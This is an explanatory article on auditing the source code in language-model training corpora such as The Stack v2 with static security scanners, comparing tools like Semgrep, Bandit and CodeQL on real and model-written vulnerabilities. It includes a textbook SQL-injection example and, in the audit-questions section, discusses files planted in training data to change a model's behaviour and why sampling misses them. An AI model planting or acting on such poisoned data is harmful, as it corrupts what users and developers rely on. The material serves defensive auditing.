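# Security Auditing of Code in Model Training Data

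## Code corpora, scanners and what an audit tries to show

Language models learn to write programs from existing source code. A developer gathers a corpus, the full set of files the model trains on, and the model learns to predict the next fragment of those files. Much of the code comes from public repositories, which contain maintained libraries as well as student exercises and abandoned prototypes. Some of it has security flaws, such as a database query that an outsider can rewrite or a delete button that works for anyone. An audit of training code looks for such flaws across the corpus. It may also look for planted documents, which are files someone put into the training data to change what the model does.

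No team can read hundreds of millions of files, so auditors rely on scanners, which are static analysis tools that inspect source code for security flaws without running it. A scanner flags code that matches one of its rules, and a person or a test must then establish whether the code is insecure. This is harder to establish in a training corpus because the files have lost much of the surrounding project, which the better scanners depend on.

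Outsiders can rarely audit the corpora behind commercial models. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* that even companies that release a model's weights, as Meta did with Code Llama, often withhold its training data. Public research therefore relies on open corpora, and The Stack v2 is a useful example because its makers documented how they built it.

### What is in The Stack v2

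BigCode, an open research collaboration stewarded by ServiceNow and Hugging Face, built The Stack v2 to train its StarCoder2 family of code models. The files come from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that crawls and preserves public source code. Lozhkov and colleagues started from the archive as it stood on 6 September 2023, took the most recently crawled version of every GitHub repository, and kept only the latest commit (saved state) of the main branch. The dataset therefore omits earlier versions of each project, and with them the record of what its programmers later repaired. It also excludes code under commercial or "copyleft" licences, but includes code with a permissive licence or no licence. BigCode's dataset card, *the-stack-v2*, lists 3.28 billion unique files from 104.2 million repositories, totalling 67.5 terabytes.

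Files described as "unique" have already been deduplicated once. Software Heritage stores the content of each file once, and any number of directories can point to it by checksum, as *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (2019) explains. A file that ten thousand projects copied unchanged is therefore a single entry.

BigCode then removed near-duplicates because models trained on near-deduplicated code had performed significantly better, according to *The Stack*, the paper on the corpus's first version. The procedure cuts each file into overlapping runs of five consecutive tokens (words or symbols) and compares the sets of runs. The Jaccard similarity of two files is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. MinHash estimates this figure from short fingerprints, which avoids comparing every pair of files in full. BigCode grouped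 files with a similarity of about 0.7 or more and kept one file per group. Roughly 40% of the permissively licensed files were duplicates or near-duplicates, and the corpus shrank to 32.1 terabytes. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news report on the corpus's successor, the team later found a bug that had made The Stack v2 discard more files than intended, so the corpus was probably smaller than it should have been.

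At a threshold of 0.7, deduplication can group a flawed file with its repaired version and keep only one of them. For example, a file of 400 tokens has 396 runs of five, which we can assume are all different. A security fix that rewrites ten consecutive tokens alters at most fourteen runs, so the two versions share 382 runs out of 410 and have a similarity of 0.93. BigCode chose which file to keep by the repository's stars and forks, with the date of the latest commit as a tiebreaker, and none of these measures security. Deduplication can also change the share of insecure files, which may be higher or lower in the deduplicated corpus than on GitHub. A flawed snippet that a thousand projects copied, for instance, counts a thousand times on GitHub but only once in the deduplicated corpus.

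StarCoder2 was trained on a filtered version of the deduplicated corpus. The filters drop machine-generated files, files with very long lines and files that consist mostly of encoded data, among others. In 32 popular languages, they reduce the count from 784 million files to 528 million, removing about 1% of Python files and about 94% of HTML files. An audit has to state which version it examined, and a label such as "full" may not be enough. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025), which matched the corpus against later fixes of the same files, counted 582.9 million unique files in what it calls the full dataset and 87.2 million in the smallest one. Its "full" dataset is much closer in size to the filtered training set than to the 3.28 billion files on BigCode's card.

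Even the right version of a dataset may differ from the text the model was trained on. Before training StarCoder2, BigCode used a model called StarPII to redact personal data, including keys and passwords, from the source code. The public dataset, however, consists of identifiers for fetching the original files from the archive. An auditor who counts hard-coded passwords in those files will presumably find more than StarCoder2 was trained on.

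### Separate files instead of buildable projects

A working program needs its source files, the libraries it imports and, in many languages, build files that list those libraries and tell a compiler how to build the program. Lozhkov and colleagues grouped the training files by repository, in random order, so that a model could learn from neighbouring files. But the repositories are incomplete, and external libraries are mostly in other repositories. When two projects contain near-identical copies of a helper file, at most one project keeps it. BigCode removed generated code and cut JSON, XML and YAML, which it treated as data formats, to 8 gigabytes each. Two of the most common build files, `package.json` for JavaScript and `pom.xml` for Java, are in these formats. Some build information survives, including 2.78 million Makefiles and text files with "requirement" in their names.

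An auditor could retrieve the missing parts of each project. Each entry in The Stack v2 includes the repository's name, the file's path and the commit identifier, which are enough to find the whole project in the Software Heritage archive. Bulk download requires an agreement with Software Heritage and the French research institute Inria, and the auditor would then still have to build millions of projects.

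The successor corpus, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, released in 2026, only partly improves on this. It includes file contents and lists every file in 224 million repositories, but 28.3 billion of its 43.9 billion entries are stubs, which record a file without its content because the file was binary, larger than 5 megabytes, or in no recognisable programming language. The version meant for training again keeps only one file from each group of near-duplicates, according to Hugging Face's description of it, so its repositories are incomplete too.

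### How a scanner works

Two short Python functions from an imaginary web shop illustrate most of the important points here. The variable `request` holds what a visitor sent, and `db` is the shop's database.

```python
def find_invoices(request, db):
    name = request.args["customer"]
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")

def delete_invoice(request, db):
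    number = request.form["invoice"]
    db.execute("DELETE FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", (number,))
```

The first function is vulnerable to SQL injection because it pastes the visitor's text into a database command. A visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name makes the condition always true and receives every customer's invoices. The second function avoids this because the question mark makes the database treat the visitor's text only as a value. However, the function doesn't check whether the visitor is allowed to delete the invoice.

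The simplest kind of scanner looks for a pattern in the syntax tree, which represents the program as nested parts. A function might contain a call, for instance, and the call might contain a string joined to a variable. Bandit, a scanner for Python, builds a tree for each file and runs a set of plugins on its nodes. A plugin for SQL injection can look for text that resembles an SQL command and that the program assembles from pieces, as `find_invoices` does. Semgrep, which handles more than thirty languages, uses rules that look like the code they are meant to find. It does somewhat more than text search. In Semgrep's own example, a search for the value 2 also matches `x = 1; y = x + 1`, because the tool infers the value of `y`.

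Pattern matching needs only one file that parses, so it suits a corpus of separate files well. However, the rule matches only the shape of the code. If `name` were a fixed word typed in by the programmer, the command would be harmless, but a rule that looks only for a joined string would still flag it.

Taint analysis tracks how data moves through a program. Each rule lists sources, where untrusted data enters the program; sinks, the dangerous calls that such data must not reach; and sanitisers, operations that make the data safe. The scanner marks data from a source as tainted, carries the mark through assignments and string joins, and flags the code if tainted data reaches a sink without passing through a sanitiser. In `find_invoices`, the mark starts at `request.args`, passes to `name` and then to the joined string, and reaches `db.execute`. A fixed word would carry no mark, so the scanner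 would not raise the false alarm described in the previous paragraph.

How far the scanner can follow data depends on the product and on which files are available. Semgrep's free Community Edition follows data within a single function, while the company's paid product also follows it across functions and files. The company warns that the free edition will therefore miss many real flaws. Semgrep's engine also considers every path through the code, including paths that can never occur, which favours speed but can produce false alarms.

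Files missing from a training corpus limit any taint analysis, free or paid. Suppose the shop's programmer had moved the first line of `find_invoices` into a helper called `get_user_input` in another file. Semgrep uses a helper of that name to show how its paid engine tracks data over several jumps, but if deduplication removed the helper's file, the engine cannot find the source. If the function instead received `name` as an argument, whether the value is dangerous would depend on the callers, which may also be missing. Imported functions can be missing too. If the code passes `name` through `clean(name)` and the definition of `clean` is absent, the scanner has to assume either that the call made the data safe, and risk missing a flaw, or that it did not, and risk a false alarm.

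CodeQL, GitHub's analysis tool, analyses the whole program. According to GitHub's *CodeQL documentation*, it creates a database from the code, runs queries against it and interprets the results. The database represents each source file as relational tables of functions, calls, variables and the links between them. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, class CodeQL among the more advanced analysers because it follows data across functions. A query can search for every route from any visitor's input to any database call, however many functions lie between.

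Making the database is the hard part. For compiled languages, CodeQL monitors the normal build and collects information each time the compiler processes a file. Microsoft's *Prepare a database for CodeQL* therefore tells users to have the directory ready to build, with all dependencies installed. C, C++, C# and Java alone account for 172 million of the 528 million training files in popular languages, and few of these can meet that condition as they stand in the corpus. GitHub's *CodeQL code scanning for compiled languages* describes a choice of build options, so the requirement is not equally strict in every case. For interpreted languages such as Python, the extractor runs directly on the source. A lone Python file will therefore yield a database, but it will have no entries for modules missing from the corpus, and a query across functions can only cover the functions that are present.

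### Why a missing check escapes the rules

None of this helps much with `delete_invoice`, which contains no dangerous construction and even follows the recommended way of passing values to a database. The function is insecure because a line is missing. In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) write that analysers are good at finding dangerous code that is present, such as SQL assembled from strings, but that a missing authorization guard or validation step often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. They regard such omissions as the dominant kind of flaw in model-written code, where the analysers they tested raised a matching flag for only 15% of the insecure programs. Lunghi and colleagues also say that pattern rules cannot detect missing authorization checks or errors in business logic.

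A rule can look for a missing permission check by flagging every deletion that no check precedes. This can work inside one company, where engineers know that every check goes through, say, a function called `require_owner`. A hundred million repositories share no such convention. Worse, the check may be elsewhere, in the function that calls `delete_invoice` or in a layer that intercepts all requests before they arrive, so the same code can be insecure in one project and secure in another. A single file may therefore not contain enough information for a scanner or a human expert to tell whether authorization is missing.

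### The basic measures

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw, such as SQL injection (CWE-89) and missing authorization (CWE-862). A CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the public identifier of one known vulnerability in one product. Scanners usually attach a CWE to the code they flag. A CVE is harder to connect with training data, because copied files lose the record of where they came from. Jahanshahi and Mockus therefore identify files by a hash of their content, which is the same in every exact copy, and trace that hash through the version histories of public projects.

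Judging a scanner requires ground truth, an independent verdict on whether each item is insecure. This may come from expert review, a security test or a working exploit. Rahman and colleagues used 899 programming tasks that come with executable security tests. Files in a corpus have no such tests, and the scanner's own flags cannot serve as ground truth because the scanner would always appear perfect when compared with them. In practice, ground truth for corpora mostly comes from expert review of a sample.

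Suppose experts have judged 1,000 files and a scanner has processed the same files. The numbers here are invented.

| | Truly insecure | Truly secure | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 810 | 870 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all files that are insecure, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The flag rate is the share of all files that the scanner flags, rightly or wrongly, here 130 of 1,000, or 13%. Recall is the share of insecure files that the scanner flags, 40 of 100, or 40%. Precision is the share of flagged files that are insecure, 40 of 130, or about 31%. The false-positive rate is the share of secure files that the scanner flags, 90 of 900, or 10%.

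Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms, but they divide by different totals, and precision depends heavily on prevalence. If the same scanner is run on 1,000 files of which only 10 are insecure, it will flag about 4 of those 10 and 99 of the 990 secure ones. Its precision drops to 4%, although the tool has not changed. Precision measured on a test set in which half the programs are insecure is therefore a poor guide to precision on a corpus in which few are.

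All of these measures also depend on the unit being counted. A long file with one bad line counts as insecure, so the share of insecure files will normally be higher than the share of insecure functions in the same code.

### Three questions for an audit

Auditors may want to find out how common insecure code is, which files are insecure, or whether a small harmful set is present at all. These questions need different kinds of evidence, but reports often shift from one to another.

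Answering the first question requires an estimate of prevalence, which an auditor can get without identifying any bad file with certainty. Experts can judge a random sample, or an auditor can scan the corpus and correct the flag rate using the scanner's recall and false-positive rate, if someone has measured both on similar code. Missed files and false flags partly cancel in the flag rate. In the table, the flag rate of 13% was fairly close to the true 10%, even though the scanner missed most of the insecure files and most of its flags were wrong.

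That cancelling doesn't help with the second question, because every error affects a particular file. If a developer deletes all 130 flagged files, 90 secure ones are lost, and 60 insecure files remain among the other 870. Prevalence falls only from 10% to about 7%. An audit that addresses this question has to test the scanner's recall and precision file by file, on code that resembles the corpus and is incomplete in the same way.

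The third question concerns files too few to affect any average. If somebody had planted 100 files among the 528 million, a random sample of one million files would contain 0.19 of them on average, so most such samples would contain none. Finding them requires searching the whole corpus with a method that has high recall for that kind of file, and a planted document need not contain a flaw that any security rule describes. BigCode ran one search of this type, scanning 654 million files with ClamAV, an antivirus program that compares files with signatures of known malware, and removed 59,442 of them, or 0.009%. The scan covered source code, pull requests, notebooks and issue threads, but not the documentation, Wikipedia articles and Stack Overflow answers that also went into StarCoder2's training data.

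## How scanners do on human-written code with known flaws

People wrote most of the code in a corpus like The Stack v2, so it makes sense to test scanners first on human-written code with known flaws. Some researchers use artificial suites with flaws inserted on purpose, such as the Juliet Test Suite for C and C++. Others use the version of a real project from just before its developers fixed a CVE.

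An artificial suite gives exact ground truth because whoever inserted a flaw knows where it is. In a real project, researchers usually infer a flaw's location from its fix, labeling the functions or files that the developers changed as insecure. The rest of the project is unlabeled and may contain unreported flaws, so recall is much easier to measure than precision on real code. Scores are also hard to compare between tools. A survey of 246 security scanners, *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), found that researchers had evaluated nearly all of them on custom benchmarks.

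### Recall on real vulnerabilities

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested six scanners on 27 programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. Of these, 111 came from a benchmark made by putting old flaws back into newer versions of the programs. The other 81 were in old versions of FFmpeg, a video tool, and Binutils, a suite of programs for handling compiled code.

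The best scanner, an anonymised commercial product, found 53% of the vulnerabilities when a flag on any affected function counted as a detection. Recall fell to 30% when the scanner also had to identify the right class of flaw, and to 20% when it had to do so for every affected function. Earlier evaluations on artificial test suites had often reported recall of around 80%. Meta's scanner Infer, for example, had found 79% of the flaws in four categories of the Juliet suite, but it was among the weakest of the six scanners on real programs.

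More recent tests on Python show a similar gap. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Python*, found that none of eight scanners detected more than about 40% of the real vulnerabilities. *PyFlow* (2026), which introduces a new scanner, follows the same approach and gives figures for eight existing ones. Its artificial set has 120 programs that a language model generated, each with one flaw, and 120 repaired versions. Its real set has 108 CVEs from 62 projects, with patched versions for 98 of them. A flag counts only if it matches both the type of flaw and the method that contains it.

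| Scanner | Approach | Recall, artificial | Recall, real CVEs | Precision, real CVEs |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Semgrep | Mainly patterns | 65.8% | 40.7% | 65.7% |
| Bearer | Mainly patterns | 59.2% | 35.2% | 62.3% |
| CodeQL | Data flow across functions | 40.8% | 31.8% | 72.3% |
| Bandit | Mainly patterns | 40.0% | 27.8% | 60.0% |
| Dlint | Mainly patterns | 49.2% | 26.9% | 72.5% |
| DevSkim | Mainly patterns | 8.3% | 13.0% | 82.4% |
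| Snyk | Data flow across functions | 70.5% | 11.9% | 80.0% |
| Pysa | Data flow across functions | 2.5% | 0% | no flags |

Following data across functions didn't guarantee a better result here. Semgrep and Bearer found more real flaws than any of the three scanners that do so, although all eight ran with default settings and some might improve with tuning. Lipp and colleagues found something similar in C, where Flawfinder, which mostly looks for calls to functions with known problems, found about as many flaws as CodeQL under two of their four criteria and flagged fewer functions. However, CodeQL produced no results for Binutils after more than two weeks, so the researchers counted all 59 flaws there as missed. Still, this is fairly good news for corpus audits, because simple scanners are the ones that can work on a single file.

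Artificial flaws are usually easier to find because they are simple. Lipp and colleagues note that inserting one often means changing a single instruction, for example to make an array index off by one. Each artificial Python program had exactly one route from untrusted input to a dangerous operation, whereas real projects have many, some through libraries and frameworks that the scanner's rules don't describe. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerabilities in Python Packages and Their Detection* (2026) collected 1,157 vulnerabilities in Python packages and concluded that the assumptions behind rule-based scanners often don't match how real code handles security.

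But an artificial suite can also be harder than real code for a particular tool. On a JavaScript suite for taint analysis, CodeQL found 85 of 117 dangerous flows and Semgrep found 5, according to *Scalable Language Agnostic Taint Tracking using Explicit Data Dependencies* (2025). A tool's score on such a suite is a poor guide to how it will do on a corpus unless the flaws in the corpus resemble those in the suite.

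Scanners may also do worse on newer CVEs. *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (2026) reports that the recall of CodeQL and Bandit dropped significantly on a set of recent Python CVEs, of which CodeQL found 22%. This is possibly because scanner developers write rules in response to published vulnerabilities, which would make older CVEs easier to find.

### Flags before and after the fix

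Recall alone can mislead, because a scanner that flags every file has perfect recall. A better test also runs the scanner on the fixed version of each file, where the flag should disappear.

*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tested scanners on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects, half of them vulnerable and half fixed. It counted a snapshot as flagged if the scanner reported any qualifying finding in the files that a commit had changed. Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable snapshots and 47.9% of the fixed ones. The 2021 release of CodeQL flagged 7.1% and 7.5%, and the 2026 release flagged 20.7% and 21.3%, so the newer release flagged more snapshots of both kinds without separating them any better. Only the 2024 release of Infer did noticeably better than chance, flagging 10.2% of the vulnerable snapshots and 5.1% of the fixed ones, and its 2026 release lost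 that advantage.

These poor results partly reflect how Tang and colleagues counted. A security fix often changes only a few lines, so any unrelated findings elsewhere in the file remain. One generic Semgrep rule accounted for 63% of that tool's qualifying findings. The researchers also examined 20 of the Semgrep pairs closely and found that 11 compared different files before and after the fix, a flaw that would push the two rates together. Every snapshot came from a project with a known vulnerability, so the test can't measure how well scanners separate insecure files from ordinary ones.

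The study shows that a flag on an insecure file may have nothing to do with the known flaw. For a 2017 vulnerability in Varnish, a web cache, Semgrep flagged six calls to `memset`, a function that fills a block of memory. Under a lenient count, Semgrep gets credit for finding this vulnerability, even though the developers fixed it by limiting a length in a different file.

The Python figures separate vulnerable from fixed code better because *PyFlow* requires the type and location to match. Semgrep's recall and precision in the table imply that it correctly flagged 44 of the 108 vulnerable versions and wrongly flagged about 23 of the 98 patched ones. Precision would be lower in a corpus audit, because this way of counting ignores flags elsewhere in the project and about half the versions in the test were vulnerable. Precision also depends heavily on the scoring method. *QLCoder* (2025) gives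 CodeQL an average precision of only 0.055 on 130 CVEs, pulled down by the 80% that CodeQL missed.

### Combining several scanners

Scanners miss different flaws, so running several raises recall. In the tests by Lipp and colleagues, the best combination of five scanners found 70% of the vulnerabilities under the most lenient criterion, compared with 53% for the best single scanner. Under the strictest criterion, recall rose from 20% to 31%. These are gains of 17 and 11 percentage points. The paper's summary gives the gain as 21 to 34 percentage points, but those figures are numbers of vulnerabilities. Infer and two other scanners that did poorly alone still helped, because they found some flaws that the rest had missed.

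The combination also flagged 15 percentage points more functions. The programs had 55,203 functions, so it flagged roughly 8,300 more to find 34 more vulnerabilities, or about 240 extra functions per additional vulnerability. Known vulnerabilities affected only 223 functions in total, so almost all of the extra flags must have been false or have pointed to unreported flaws.

Liu and colleagues found 66.7% of the real vulnerabilities in Python code by pooling the results of all eight scanners. Pooling helped less in an earlier Java study by Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*, where all the scanners together missed 70.9% of the vulnerabilities.

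Pooling scanners' results makes the most sense when an auditor wants to find particular insecure files and can review many false flags. It is less obviously useful for estimating prevalence, because the scanners' errors overlap by an unknown amount and the auditor would have to measure the recall and false-positive rate of the combination.

### Which types of flaw scanners find

Lipp and colleagues grouped the vulnerabilities into broad CWE classes. Depending on the criterion, the six scanners together found 34% to 68% of the 117 flaws in the handling of memory and other resources (CWE-664), and 41% to 76% of the 29 flaws in which the program failed to handle an exceptional condition, such as a null pointer (CWE-703).

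The scanners flagged an affected function for 78% of calculation errors (CWE-682), but they often seem to have given the wrong class. The researchers' example is `xmlMemStrdupLoc`, a function in the library Libxml2 that copies a string. It calculates how much memory the copy needs, but if the string is long enough, the calculation overflows, the program reserves too little memory, and the copy runs past the end of it. None of the six scanners flagged the line with the calculation. Flawfinder and CodeQL flagged the later call to `strcpy`, which does the copying, because rules usually describe the dangerous operation where an error takes effect. An auditor who only wants to know whether the file is insecure can use that flag, but a count of flaws by CWE would put this one in the wrong class.

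The scanners did worst on flaws in control flow (CWE-691), such as a loop that an attacker can keep running forever, and on failures to neutralise untrusted input (CWE-707). They found and correctly classified only 2 of the 19 flaws in these classes. Fewer of the scanners had rules for these classes than for the others.

Li and colleagues report that the flaws scanners missed in Java were mostly outside resource control and input neutralisation, so neutralisation was among the classes scanners detected better there. This is probably because the same CWE class covers different flaws in Java and C. In a Java web application, failing to neutralise input often means SQL injection or something similar, where the sources and sinks are well known. In the C programs, the class includes missing checks on array positions, which are harder to describe in a general rule. But Li and colleagues also point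 out that the scanners missed many flaws for which they already had rules.

Scanners have particular difficulty finding missing checks that are specific to one project. Tang and colleagues describe a case in BlueZ, the Bluetooth software for Linux, where the fix involved a check on whether two devices were bonded (paired). CodeQL has queries about authentication, but none covered this check. The missing permission check in `delete_invoice` is the same kind of flaw.

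Scanners can also lose track of data when it moves between programs. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) compares a scanner from the security company Snyk with AI agents on a Snyk benchmark. The benchmark includes seven cases of cross-site scripting (CWE-79) that span several files and let an attacker run their own code in a web page. No tool matched more than four of them. In five of the seven, data passed from server code to a page in the browser, for example from a Go program to a JavaScript interface.

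### From whole projects to loose files

Most of these studies gave the scanner a whole project, whereas a corpus audit may have only loose files. The best way to measure how much detection suffers would be to run the same scanner on the same CVEs with and without the surrounding project. No published study appears to have done this, so the evidence is only indirect.

The Snyk benchmark gives a rough idea of how much recall a scanner could lose when files are separated. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* reports that Snyk's scanner found 40 of the 46 vulnerabilities that were each contained in a single file and 49 of the 62 that spread over several files, for an overall recall of 82%. If separating the files made every multi-file vulnerability undetectable, recall would fall to 37%. The real loss would probably be smaller, since a pattern rule can still flag a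 dangerous call without tracing where its data comes from. The benchmark also comes from Snyk, whose own scanner does well on it.

The share of flaws that depend on other code varies a lot between datasets. *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (2024) found that the code that needs repair and the code that triggers the vulnerability were in different functions in 24.3% of cases. In the benchmark that Lipp and colleagues used, this was true in only 5 of 111 cases. Neither figure directly measures how much detection suffers when files are scanned without the rest of their project, because two functions can be in the same file.

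The loss also depends on the scanner. Bandit and the free edition of Semgrep make little or no use of other files, so separating the files shouldn't change their results much. Their recall on real Python CVEs, 28% and 41%, may therefore be a reasonable first guess for similar flaws in a corpus. CodeQL's 32% is less likely to apply there because its queries can use the whole project.

The Semgrep test by Tang and colleagues came closest to a corpus audit, since they gave the tool only the changed files. Every run reported success, but 79% of the cases had parser errors or timeouts, and in 109 cases Semgrep scanned no files. The researchers counted those 109 cases as having no findings. An auditor who does the same with a corpus will mix files the scanner couldn't read with files in which it found nothing, so it's important to record the two separately.

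CodeQL has trouble even with complete projects. Its automatic build failed on 71% of the repositories in *Finding 709 Defects in 258 Projects* (2023), a study of embedded software. The researchers then wrote build scripts by hand, which took 45 to 60 minutes per repository and worked for 60% of them. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java* (2026), the benchmark came with build scripts, but only 167 of 213 vulnerable versions built and produced a report. Newer CodeQL releases can read C and C++ without a build. Tang and colleagues used this feature for the 2024 and 2026 releases, but missing header files, which hold shared definitions, still left some of the code incomplete.

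Scanners could have higher recall on a training corpus than on projects with CVEs. Those projects tend to be used and maintained, and Lipp and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 77% of open-source projects used at least one static analysis tool. Developers may therefore have removed many of the easy flaws before anyone could report them as CVEs. A training corpus also contains exercises and abandoned prototypes that nobody ever scanned, where simple flaws such as the one in `find_invoices` are probably more common. Nobody has measured whether any gain on those files makes up for the recall lost when the rest of the project is missing.

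## How scanners do on code written by models

Any corpus collected from public repositories today will include code written by language models, so auditors need to know how well scanners work on it. Tests on model-written code also avoid two weaknesses of the CVE studies. The programs are mostly short and self-contained, so scanners can analyze them without the rest of a project. Researchers also choose the task, so they can measure precision as well as recall by writing security tests for it or asking experts about one specific flaw.

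Scanners' recall on code written by models ranges from about 4% to 94%. Most of this spread seems to come from how researchers chose the programming tasks.

### Matching totals, mismatched verdicts

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared Semgrep and CodeQL with human verdicts on 1,080 Python samples. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote ten samples for each of 108 tasks, criticising its own code and then improving it. The tasks came from a benchmark, and each was designed to elicit one CWE. One reviewer checked every sample for that flaw, and a second independently checked one sample per task.

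The reviewers judged 61% of the samples secure, while Semgrep classed 60% as secure and CodeQL 80%. Semgrep's results matched the reviewers' on only 65% of individual samples, even though the totals were nearly equal. CodeQL's matched on 61%. A tool that never flagged anything would also have matched on 61%, the share the reviewers judged secure.

The match rate and the flag rate together determine recall. About 420 samples were insecure and 660 secure, and Semgrep flagged about 430. If *x* of the flagged samples were insecure, then 430 − *x* were secure, and Semgrep correctly did not flag the other 230 + *x* secure samples, so it matched the reviewers on 230 + 2*x* samples. Setting this equal to 65% of 1,080 gives an *x* of about 236, for a recall of 56%.

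The paper's results table gives Semgrep a recall of 54%, which is close enough to the calculated figure. For CodeQL, the same calculation gives 26% but the table gives 34%, and these can't both be right. The table is probably more reliable, because its recall and precision for CodeQL imply the reported flag rate of 20%. They also imply that CodeQL matched the reviewers on 68% of samples instead of 61%. The counts below follow from the table, rounded to the nearest ten.

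| | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---:|---:|
| Insecure, flagged | 230 | 140 |
| Insecure, missed | 190 | 280 |
| Secure, flagged | 210 | 70 |
| Secure, not flagged | 450 | 590 |
| Recall | 54% | 34% |
| Precision | 52% | 67% |
| False-positive rate | 32% | 11% |

Semgrep's total was right only because its misses and false flags happened to cancel out, which depends on the share of samples that are insecure. If only 5% had been insecure and Semgrep had kept the same recall and false-positive rate, it would still have flagged about a third of all samples.

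The two tools' recall is not far from their 41% and 32% on CVEs in human-written Python. Combining them helped little, because both flagged the same 30% of insecure samples. Together they found about 58%, compared with 54% for Semgrep alone. Of the samples that both tools flagged, 76% were insecure.

Firouzi and Ghafari describe one flaw that neither scanner flagged. The program redirects visitors to another page and uses a pattern to check that the address belongs to `example.com`. An attacker can get around this by putting `example.com` before an @ sign and their own domain after it, because a browser treats the part before the sign as a user name. GPT-4o often offered this code as secure, but it fixed the flaw when the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects. A rule that looks for a missing check is unlikely to catch this flaw, because the program has a check, though an inadequate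 one.

The reviewers looked only for the flaw each task was meant to elicit. Both scanners often reported other types of flaw, and nobody checked whether those reports were right. Some of the "secure" samples may therefore be insecure in another way, and the scanners' true precision could be higher than the figures in the table.

### How the choice of tasks changes recall

Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on programs that three models wrote for three Python benchmarks, each with its own ground truth. SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks with security tests. BaxBench asks for small web applications, and the researchers used 84 tasks and attacked each running application with working exploits. RiskyPy has 73 tasks, and a language model judged whether each program had an exploitable flaw. RiskyPy includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a test model's solution, so the scanners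 should do unusually well on it.

The table covers only programs that did what the task asked. It leaves out one combination of model and benchmark that had only 12 such programs. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Benchmark | Model | Insecure programs | Precision | Recall | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.3% | 83.3% | 5.6% | 8% |
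| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B | 81.1% | 80.0% | 5.3% | 6% |
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 62.0% | 75.0% | 4.2% | 2% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 31% |
| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 41.0% | 38.6% | 32.4% | 36% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 56.6% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 70% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B | 58.0% | 61.2% | 81.0% | 71% |
| RiskyPy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93.8% | 86% |

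On RiskyPy, the scanners had a recall of 94% for one model's programs, but they also flagged 86% of that model's secure programs. The tasks call for tools such as `eval`, which runs text as code, or an XML parser with known risks, and the scanners flag these whether or not an attacker could exploit them in that program.

Precision can mislead in the same way. If a scanner flagged programs at random, its precision would on average equal the share of programs that are insecure, so precision is informative only to the extent that it exceeds this base rate. Among the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote for SecEvalPlus, 83% of those flagged were insecure, compared with 87% of all working programs. The scanners did somewhat better on DeepSeek's programs for that benchmark, with a precision of 75% against a base rate of 62%, but this result is based on only 12 flagged programs out of 347.

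On BaxBench, the scanners flagged secure applications by DeepSeek slightly more often than insecure ones. The most common flag came from a Semgrep rule against servers that accept connections from any address. The tasks explicitly require this so that the tests can reach the server from outside its container. A corpus will contain many web servers set up this way, so an auditor should check which rules produce most of the flags before reporting a total. Tang and colleagues had the same trouble with C and C++ code.

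SecEvalPlus is difficult for scanners because many of its flaws have no pattern in the syntax for a rule to match. The scanners flagged almost none of its code, whether secure or insecure. Of the three benchmarks, it is probably the best guide to flaws such as the missing permission check in `delete_invoice`.

Rahman and colleagues found something similar in a larger test, with four scanners and 12 models. The scanners raised a flag of the right type for 15% of the insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones. In the whole test, 14,495 of 38,774 working programs (37%) were insecure. At those rates, about 43% of flagged programs would be insecure, only slightly more than the 37% expected from picking programs at random.

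The researchers also tested whether scanners could choose the safest of six programs that a model had written for the same task. They kept only sets with at least one secure and one insecure working program. The program with the fewest relevant flags was secure 55.7% of the time, compared with 54.0% for a random choice. Flags like these probably won't help an auditor much in deciding which of several similar files to keep in a corpus, for example when removing near-duplicates.

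### What a clean scan means

An auditor who removes flagged files can still be left with many insecure ones. In Firouzi and Ghafari's counts, about 30% of the samples that Semgrep didn't flag were insecure, as were 32% of those that CodeQL didn't flag, compared with 39% of all samples. On SecEvalPlus, 61.5% of DeepSeek's unflagged programs were insecure, compared with 62.0% of all its working programs, so a clean scan was almost no evidence that a program was secure.

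Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, tried to attack programs that had passed both Bandit and Semgrep. They started with 1,355 Python files from three security datasets, 654 of which neither scanner flagged. An AI agent read the unflagged files and proposed 394 possible flaws in 235 of them. A second agent then wrote attacks and ran them in an isolated container. It made five attempts on each possible flaw, and the researchers counted the flaw as confirmed if at least three succeeded.

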